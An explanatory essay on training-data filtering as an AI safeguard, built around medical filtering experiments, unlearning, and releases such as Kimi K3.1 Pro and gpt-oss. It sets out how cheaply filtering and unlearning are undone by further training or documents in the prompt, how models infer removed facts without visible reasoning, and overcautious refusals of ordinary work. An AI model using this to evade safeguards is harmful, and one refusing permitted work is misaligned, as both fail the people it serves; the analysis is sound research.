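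The clearest sign that medicine and biology share features inside a model came when Glarou and Jaggi retrained the RMU models on medical papers. At 521 million parameters, biology task loss was 0.70 nats higher after RMU than after filtering alone. Once each model had trained on enough PubMed text to match the baseline's PubMed loss, the gap was 0.01 nats. This took only about 160,000 tokens, far too few to teach a model biology. The medical text must have restored access to biology that the model still had, which suggests that RMU had disrupted features both fields used. Retraining also closed most of the gap in the two smaller models for which they report these figures.

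### Biology thrown away and biology never taught

When a filter damages a model's knowledge of biology, some of the damage comes from useful text it removed by mistake. The rest comes from medical text it removed correctly, which would also have taught the model some biology. A page about asthma, for instance, may explain how smooth muscle contracts.

A better classifier can make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect one would remove the page about asthma. The developer would then have to find or write other text that explains smooth muscle without discussing medicine.

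Four models would be enough to separate the two kinds of damage. Researchers would first run an ordinary document filter and have a stronger annotator sort the removed pages into those that really are medical and those removed by mistake. They would then train one model on each of these corpora:

| Pages removed | What a comparison with the full corpus would show |
|---|---|
| None | The baseline |
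| Only the truly medical pages | The loss of biology that medical text would have taught |
| Only the pages removed by mistake | The cost of the filter's mistakes |
| Both | The total damage from the ordinary filter |

If the four biology losses are L₀, L_med, L_err and L_both, the two effects are L_med − L₀ and L_err − L₀. They may not add up to the total, and the difference is

L_both − L_med − L_err + L₀

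A positive result would mean that the two groups of pages can partly substitute for each other. The model might be able to learn about smooth muscle from either a page on asthma or a page on animal anatomy that the filter would remove by mistake, and perform worse only when both are missing.

The researchers should replace the removed pages with pages on law or history, so that extra biology text doesn't hide some of the damage to the model's knowledge of biology. They should test with both exam questions and research abstracts, since the two gave opposite results before. They should also train each model several times, because the effects could be as small as the differences between training runs.

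Such an experiment would take fairly little compute at 113 million parameters, where Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on a single chip. A model of that size needs about 2.3 billion tokens, and a 20% filter would remove around 450 million. If a page averages 1,000 tokens, the annotator would have to sort 450,000 pages, nine times as many as they labelled for their own classifier. Training a fifth model with the medical pages left in but their medical tokens hidden could show how much of the biology in those pages is in the surrounding text.

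No one appears to have published this full comparison for medicine. Glarou and Jaggi note that they didn't systematically vary the quality of their classifier, so their results can't show how much harm its mistakes did. Those mistakes could do additional harm under suppression, because the annotator judged about 6% of the pages that the model trained against to be non-medical.

The partial evidence suggests that discarded biology text is the larger problem. Token filtering discards less of this text than document filtering does, and it preserved more of the model's biology in Rathi and Radford's matched comparison. The strict Wikipedia filter did most of its harm by removing articles about the neighbouring sciences themselves.

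There is less evidence on how much biology a model learns from medical text. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) compared models trained on different specialist collections and found that training on one field sometimes helped with another and sometimes hurt. The researchers think this depends on how similar the fields are. Medicine and biology are similar enough that medical text seems likely to help somewhat with biology, probably most in physiology and immunology, which the medical experiments mostly count as medicine anyway.

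## What a filtered model can still do with medical questions

Filtered models still answer medical questions. Rathi and Radford print their largest chat models' answers to five randomly chosen health questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered baseline correctly described food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The document-filtered model correctly identified food as the source, but attributed the illness to other bacteria and toxins from fungi. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The one trained with token removal described botulism as the formation of a new, larger cell.

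Document filtering seems to reduce a model's medical knowledge without removing all of it. The document-filtered model suggested anticoagulants for a clot in an artery, and chemotherapy, radiation and surgery for lung cancer, all of which doctors use. After token filtering, the sensible parts of the answers are mostly general health advice. For example, the loss-masked model recommended whole foods and 150 minutes of exercise a week for diabetes. It could have learned this from wellness pages, which stay in the training data because Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine excludes them.

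The filtered models' answers also draw on ordinary knowledge where medical knowledge is missing. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three produced text about low temperatures, apparently taking "cold" to mean cold weather. None answered "I don't know." Five questions are too few to generalize from, but a user would have trouble telling from the tone which answers to trust.

### Recognising medical text

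A model can recognise medical text without understanding it. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from the rest. The classifier worked nearly as well on the filtered models as on the baseline. It did somewhat worse on small token-filtered models, but the gap closed as the models grew.

The token-filtered models were substantially worse than the baseline and the document-filtered model at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers, though all the models were about equally good at distinguishing either subject from non-medical text. Rathi and Radford took the papers from medRxiv, a website for medical papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. They ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters, so larger ones might do better.

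The token-filtered models seem to recognise medical questions but have trouble telling one medical topic from another. A developer therefore can't easily give such a model different rules for different topics, for example to discuss strokes but decline questions about infections.

### Refusing medical questions

If a developer wants the model to decline every medical question, the model may only need to recognize such questions. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the training three times with different random seeds.

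The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the baseline, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The document-filtered model learned the refusal rule badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The result for token removal is surprising because earlier research found that models that had seen less toxic language were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford think the tasks differ because toxic remarks mostly use ordinary words, which a model has seen even if it has never seen them used as insults. Medical words, however, are nearly new to a model trained with token removal, so it only has to learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar.

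This explanation fits the two token filters, because medical words stay visible under loss masking and become familiar. It is harder to use it to explain why the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the baseline on medical ones. Its trouble may have had more to do with learning to write refusals than with the lack of medical training data.

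The baseline was also easy to beat. It refused at most half of the health questions, since another model could refuse twice as often. A large commercial model with extensive refusal training would leave less room for improvement.

### Working out medicine from biology

A capable model might recover some medicine by reasoning from the biology it kept. Suppose it knows that bacteria need certain enzymes to build their cell walls, and that human cells have none. It could work out that blocking those enzymes might kill bacteria without harming the patient, which is how penicillin works.

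A filtered model couldn't work out from biology the right dose of a drug or how many people are allergic to it, because doctors learned those things from patients. Biology also doesn't reliably predict which treatments work, since most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. The model should therefore be able to infer medical explanations more easily than clinical practice.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as "deeply" unlearned only if nobody can derive it from the model's remaining facts using a given set of inference rules. For example, deleting "Ann is Ben's mother" achieves little if the model still knows that Ben is Ann's son.

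Preventing every such inference means deleting some of the supporting facts too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact back to its premises and choosing which to cut. For medicine, many of those premises are biology. To make the penicillin explanation impossible to derive, a developer would have to remove something about cell walls or enzymes, which a selective filter is supposed to keep.

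The best-known evidence that models can piece together missing facts comes from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave five famous cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances and directions from each city to places at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single example identified the city. The model could still identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a typical food, without writing out any reasoning.

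GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. The researchers found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and on more complex problems. GPT-3.5 did worse when up to 200 of the examples were in its prompt instead of its training data, which suggests that it worked out the cities during training.

This is weaker evidence about medicine than it first appears, because GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. A filtered model would have to construct medical knowledge it had never learned, using hints scattered through text on other subjects rather than the thousands of tidy examples on one subject that GPT-3.5 had.

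Later tests have similar limits. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after learning descriptions of invented chatbots, could infer which one had produced sample replies for some behaviours but not others. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models and found that multi-step questions could still elicit supposedly removed facts. But those facts may still have been stored in the weights, so the models didn't necessarily derive them from other knowledge.

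Maiwald and colleagues came closer to a direct test with proteins. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model without viral proteins or their close relatives, then fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The average rank correlation between its predictions and measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning.

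The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The original gap was about 0.116, so training both models on the permitted data closed only about a fifth of it, although that data clearly helped the filtered model with the forbidden subject. It is hard to say whether the same would hold for medicine, because predicting the effects of mutations isn't much like reasoning from a biology textbook.

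Another approach is to train a model only on old text and ask about later discoveries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford propose this in *Introducing talkie* (2026), using a 13-billion-parameter model. Willison (2026) reports that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. A medical version could ask about sulfa drugs, which doctors began using in the 1930s. But the model would also lack all later biology, so the test would be harder than it would be for a model with only medicine filtered out.

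Leaked text can make such results look better than they are. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that when a model is right about something after its cutoff date, the training data may contain a stray modern document. A medical test would have the same problem, because even a very thorough filter misses some medical text.

Rathi and Radford worry that much larger models could learn a removed subject from very few examples, either in the training data or in a prompt. They recall that GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped build, picked up basic French although its developers trained it on English documents, some of which contained an occasional French phrase.

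The medical experiments can't show how much a very large model could learn from so little or work out for itself, because even their largest model can barely reason, unlike leading models. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that language models have already contributed to solving open scientific problems. In its experiments on two families of models, models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A filtered model is missing a whole field, which is a bigger gap to fill by reasoning, but a leading model might still fill some of it.

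Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even then. A model that has to work out medicine step by step will normally write its reasoning down, which gives a monitoring classifier much more text to examine than a short answer from memory. The city experiment is a partial counterexample, because GPT-3.5 inferred the city without writing anything down, but identifying a city is far simpler than working out a treatment. Monitoring helps only if the developer controls the computer the model runs on.

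### Using documents supplied with the question

A model doesn't need to reason if the answer is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained without weapons-related biology. They took 1,000 abstracts from papers on the removed subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts who hadn't read the abstract and trivial for those who had.

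Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. When given the abstracts, they scored only slightly below the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the baseline may have benefited from combining the abstracts with what it had learned in training.

The test shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a short passage that contains it. It doesn't show that the model could search for the right papers, notice that two of them conflict, or apply them to a new problem. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that when the information is easy to find, the user could look it up without the model. That is less reassuring if the model can combine dozens of papers that the user couldn't understand.

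None of the medical filtering experiments included an open-book test, and the result might depend on the type of filter. A document-filtered model is still trained on many medical words in the remaining pages, so it should be able to use a page from a drug guide fairly well. Token removal hides those words throughout training, so the model might be unable to use the page even if it contains the answer. A model trained with loss masking would probably fall in between.

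A model that understands cells, enzymes and infection has most of what it needs to follow a medical article, so the more biology the filter leaves intact, the more useful the model will be once it has the right documents. That would be an advantage for a hospital that wants the model to answer only from approved guidelines.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking could prevent much of this use of documents. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous text, so it interferes with the model's use of text it is given as well as its recall. But none of their models resisted the combination of further training and a supplied abstract.

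### Learning medicine again

Further training is the most direct way to restore a filtered model's medical ability, and researchers usually measure how many tokens it takes. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's token-removal model needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to match the baseline's loss on medical articles. The loss-masking model needed three times as much as the RMU model, and the document-filtering model needed 1.5 times as much.

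RMU had looked much stronger before this training. Its loss on medical text was 10.73 nats, about three times that of the token-removal model, but it fell steeply within a couple of steps. The filtered models improved more gradually. A high initial loss is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will last.

Glarou and Jaggi made the same kind of measurement at four model sizes. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model needed to match the baseline's PubMed loss.

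| Parameters | Document filtering | RMU after document filtering | Token filtering | Suppression with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Undoing RMU took more text than undoing document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment but less in Rathi and Radford's. The two results don't conflict, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered documents, so there were two safeguards to undo. The results do differ for token removal, which took about twice as much text to undo as document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model but nearly nine times as much in Rathi and Radford's. Glarou and Jaggi's ratio rose with model size, which may explain part of the difference.

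All these amounts are tiny. Training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would take a single H100, a common AI chip, well under a minute. Document filtering would last a couple of seconds.

However, a model could match the baseline's PubMed loss without fully relearning medicine, because some of the improvement may come from learning how medical papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi continued training their two largest models for longer, up to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens. At the end, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. Relearning enough to pass a licensing exam would probably take far more text than the table suggests.

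O'Brien and colleagues used a stricter test, because they looked at answers to questions about the removed subject. Their filtered models were still noticeably behind the baseline after training on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the baseline's level after a small fraction of that training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 300-million-token run costs about $50 in computing time. That run would have restored most of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but perhaps not all of it.

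For Maiwald and colleagues' own protein models, a full recovery cost around $1 at 150 million parameters, about $15 at 650 million and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. Even at 3 billion, it took less than half a percent of the computation used to pretrain the model. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than filtering had.

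The amount of data needed to relearn the filtered material, as a share of pretraining tokens, fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments but rose in the protein experiments. These shares are hard to compare because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, whereas larger medical models trained on more. Filtering also left larger protein models further behind their unfiltered counterparts. The larger models learned faster from each batch of viral sequences, but not fast enough to offset the wider gap.

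### Why "robust" and "cheap to undo" are both fair

Rathi and Radford call filtering robust, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it isn't a robust safeguard by itself. Rathi and Radford compare filtering with unlearning, and a 13-fold improvement is large. Maiwald and colleagues consider the total effort needed to undo filtering, which can still be very small after a 13-fold increase. O'Brien and colleagues call their models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust because they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

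How well filtering protects an open-weight model depends mainly on how hard the removed data is to get. Anyone can download medical papers, so a medical filter would hardly delay someone who wanted to train the medicine back in. The protein sequences that Maiwald and colleagues removed are mostly public too. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good text on real weapons could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise. They add that someone who can run a short training job can almost certainly run a longer one, so extra computing time is a weak barrier.

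Companies often fine-tune a downloaded open-weight model on their own documents, which can accidentally disable a safeguard. Filtering also protects against this. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text, a safeguard called circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models learned nothing about the removed subject.

Users of a closed model normally can't retrain its weights, so it is less dangerous if the model can easily relearn the filtered subject, and this can even help the developer. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered version to the public and training the missing subject back into a second version for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the same filtered model gets access to a restricted database when it answers trusted users. Both plans require the developer to have a reliable way to decide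 whom to trust. The second also requires the developer to control what the model can read, which would be nearly impossible for medicine if the model can search the web.

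## What released models show

A few developers have filtered the training data of publicly released models. These models are far larger than any in the medical experiments, so they could help show whether filtering spares neighbouring skills at full scale. They provide little evidence so far because the developers have published hardly anything about how filtering affected the models' other abilities.

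### Removing hacking from a coding model

The most informative release is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is built on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and put its weights on the download site Hugging Face in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, so the forget domain is hacking and the closest retained domain is ordinary programming.

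Moonshot noticed that its model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes two sources of this improvement that the company identified and removed. One was security text in the general data used for mid-training, a stage that follows the main part of pretraining. The other was a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks.

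It then tested versions with and without the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. For comparison, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek.

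Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the hacking score by 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the test may have had only 21 tasks: the four scores match 19, 17, 7 and 18 correct answers out of 21. In that case, the cuts made a difference of two tasks, and the margin of error on the released model's score would be about ±17 points. A larger test might have shown a much bigger effect, or none.

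Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a fair test of cutting hacking material from the later stages of training but a poor test of pretraining filtering, so it is weak evidence that hacking and programming are too entangled to separate. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more training after pretraining, so anything K3 had already learned about security was still in the weights. Rathi and Radford found that starting a medical filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective, and Moonshot started later than that.

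The older model, K3, is a reason to think a model can have one of the two skills without the other. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, evaluated K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, though ahead of another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, may explain the gap. If the other model refuses to write exploits, its answers won't contain any, so K3's training data may have been filtered by accident.

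On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. The two models are fairly close at programming but very far apart at hacking. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and five points on the coding test could be a large improvement. Still, K3 shows that a model can be good at programming while being mediocre at hacking.

### What the cuts did to ordinary coding

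K3.1 Pro scores well on ordinary coding. Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives coding agents realistic tasks to carry out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. These results rule out a severe loss of coding ability from the cuts, but not a moderate one, because K3.1 Pro also received much more training than K3, which could have hidden any damage.

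Measuring selectivity requires scores for both versions of the model in both the forget domain and the closest retained domain. Maier and Constantin report three of these four scores, but not the coding score for the version trained without the cuts. Suppose the cuts harmed coding a third as much as they harmed hacking, which is about the worst result for biology on the medical exams. The uncut version would then have scored about 69% on Terminal-Bench and beaten Opus 5.5, and the published scores give no reason to think this unlikely.

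The cuts put K3.1 Pro's ability to find and repair security flaws at greater risk than its general coding skill. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Those teams look for the same flaws that attackers do. Testing that ability would show much more about the side effects of the cuts than another test of building websites, just as immunology questions would show more about the side effects of a medical filter than history questions.

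In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to find out whether a filter could remove offensive hacking without harming other software engineering. He thought this was plausibly difficult, but noted that he had once thought the same about biology. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) calls Moonshot's results "pretty weak" and complains that the headlines didn't reflect this. He had in mind a Reuters story, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), which opens by reporting that Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive abilities. That is true compared with the version Moonshot kept, but the released model is more than twice as good at this test as the one it replaced.

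Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing an open model that extended what the best models can do in cyberattacks, which is a more modest aim than removing the skill. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A developer with that aim can stop filtering long before it seriously damages neighbouring skills, but one who wants to remove the skill can't stop that early.

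### Weapons text and viral sequences

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In the model card, the document that describes a model at release, OpenAI wrote that it had removed harmful content in pretraining, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing an existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

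O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers who report filtering, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, don't describe their methods, how much data they removed, or precisely how the filtering changed the model's abilities. Outsiders can test gpt-oss on biology, but they can't tell whether an unfiltered version would have scored higher.

A mildly encouraging outside result comes from the preparedness report for Code World Model, which compared four open models on BioLP-bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The larger gpt-oss model did best, so OpenAI's filter evidently didn't ruin its practical biology. But the four models differed in size, training and much else, so gpt-oss could have come first even if the filter had weakened its biology a good deal.

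Developers of biological models have removed data too. They left viruses that infect humans out of the DNA sequences used to train Evo 2, an open-weight model, and left viral data out of the training set for the protein model ESM3-open. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that Evo 2's filter did not remove all the relevant knowledge and that further training could restore more of it. They also report that the model's predictions remained too unreliable to be easily misused.

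For part of that work, they compared Evo 2 with an unfiltered model, ESM2, which reads proteins instead of DNA. The two models differ too much for the comparison to show how filtering affected either viral or non-viral performance. Maiwald and colleagues provide much better evidence on that point in their protein experiments, because they trained matching unfiltered models themselves.

### Why developers rarely publish an unfiltered twin

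Comparing a leading model with an unfiltered version would take a second pretraining run, which hardly any company would pay for just to measure a side effect. Moonshot's comparison was relatively cheap because both versions started from K3. Developers of open-weight models also don't want people to download the unfiltered version, but they could publish its scores and keep its weights private, as Moonshot did.

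Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid discussing their pretraining data because of competition and copyright. She said of filtering, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

Neither obstacle prevents a developer from running its actual filter over its actual data, training two small models of the size that O'Brien and colleagues used, and publishing their biology scores. Training each model would take roughly 16,000 hours on an H100 chip, or a little over $30,000 at $2 an hour. This test wouldn't show what happens at full scale, but it would reveal a filter that removes half of immunology. Maier suggests asking other developers for the kind of comparison that Moonshot made.

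### Whether a filter can be narrow enough

In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic used filtering to remove some weapons-related knowledge without a significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. But Anthropic is doubtful about filtering and later decided not to rely on it for chemical and biological weapons.

Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and removing more gave mixed results. The employee expected that a filter strong enough to make a model truly unhelpful with weapons would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the model much less useful to scientists. Such a filter might not work for long, because models increasingly look things up instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen conversations, which it can update when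 people find ways around them. It reportedly filtered some of this text for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but could not show that the model was below its danger threshold.

This is worth taking seriously, since few outsiders have worked with models that large. But Anthropic hasn't described the experiments in detail. Its summary leaves out how much the broader filters damaged the models' knowledge of ordinary biology, how carefully Anthropic built the filters, and whether it replaced the removed pages with harmless biology, a step that can repair much of the damage. The most important claim, that an effective filter would have to be very broad, is a prediction about work that Anthropic didn't do.

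O'Brien and colleagues report a more hopeful result. Their filtered models fell to about chance on weapons-related questions when the answer options were hidden, and general scores changed little. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the goals were so different. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model with 6.9 billion parameters to fail a test of facts, while Anthropic wanted a leading model to be of no real help to someone trying to build a weapon, even with web search. A narrow filter might achieve the first goal and fall far short of the second.

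A stronger version of the sceptical view holds that no filter could be narrow enough, because the useful skill and the dangerous one are the same. A 2026 article on terrorism in CTC Sentinel, a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that a model trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will inevitably understand explosives. This is plausible for reasoning, and the medical experiments can't refute it because their models barely reason. It is less convincing for knowledge, because even a chemist with a doctorate has to look up many details, and a model that lacks them will be slower and make more mistakes.

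According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, filtering is more effective for broad domains than for narrow behaviours. Medicine is a broad domain, which probably helps to explain why the filters in the medical experiments worked so well. The finding is awkward for biologists, because if a developer also has to filter a broad domain to remove weapons knowledge, that domain will include much of virology and probably some immunology.

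O'Brien has become more pessimistic, though for a different reason. He now thinks that filtering prevents a model from learning a subject but can't by itself make an open-weight model safe, because attackers can train the knowledge back in or supply it in documents. He worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic. In 2025 he played down the danger from documents, arguing that anyone who could find them could read them without a model. Now that agents do so much of his own work, he calls that a mistake, which he attributes to thinking of models as chatbots. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, and he wants developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from learning or using the removed subject later.

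If narrow filters do too little, the obvious response is to remove more data, which would also remove more biology. But that loss is harder to justify if even a thorough filter only delays an attacker.

### A filtered model for the public and a full one for specialists

A developer could accept a broad filter and give the missing science back to the people who need it. The proposal works like this:

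1. Pretrain one model on filtered data.
2. Make a copy, finish its training in the normal way and release it to everyone.
3. Train a second copy on the text that the filter removed, then finish its training too.
4. Offer the second version only to people who have registered and shown that they have a legitimate use for it.

The filter doesn't have to be very selective if specialists can use the full version. If it removes half of immunology, an immunologist can use that version, and most other people will never notice. The public version might still contain as much biology as a first-year doctoral student knows. A doctor treating an unusual infection would also benefit from the full version, since O'Brien and colleagues' weapons filter removed many papers on biomedicine, public health and virology.

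The second version should take much less compute than a second full pretraining run. If the filter removes a tenth of the data, training on that tenth takes roughly a tenth of the compute. But the developer has to do the later stages twice, and Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from those stages. It is also unclear whether a model that learns virology last becomes as good at it as one that learned it alongside everything else. The retraining in the medical experiments was too brief to show this.

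Deciding who gets access would be harder than training the model. Doctors in many countries have licence numbers that a company could check, and professors have university addresses. A student, a nurse or a biologist at a three-person company may have no credential that is as easy to check. Hospitals that run models on their own computers to keep patient records private would have to use the public version, because the developer would lose control of the full version's weights if it shared them.

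The proposal would also suit weapons knowledge much better than medicine. Very few people need advanced virology, but nearly everyone asks medical questions, so a public model without medicine would serve doctors but fail their patients. Removing knowledge that is a real hazard would mostly leave out specialists, whom a developer might be able to identify.

Parts of the arrangement already exist. Moonshot has trained a fuller version of K3.1 Pro and a trimmed one, and the public can download only the trimmed one. Anthropic takes a looser approach with its model Fable, which has guardrails for some kinds of AI research. O'Brien, a safety researcher, found that they flagged his ordinary work on making training runs more efficient, which left him with the less capable Opus for those tasks. This happened because the guardrails respond to the request, regardless of who makes it. Biologists could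 expect similar trouble from any safeguard that doesn't take the user's identity into account.
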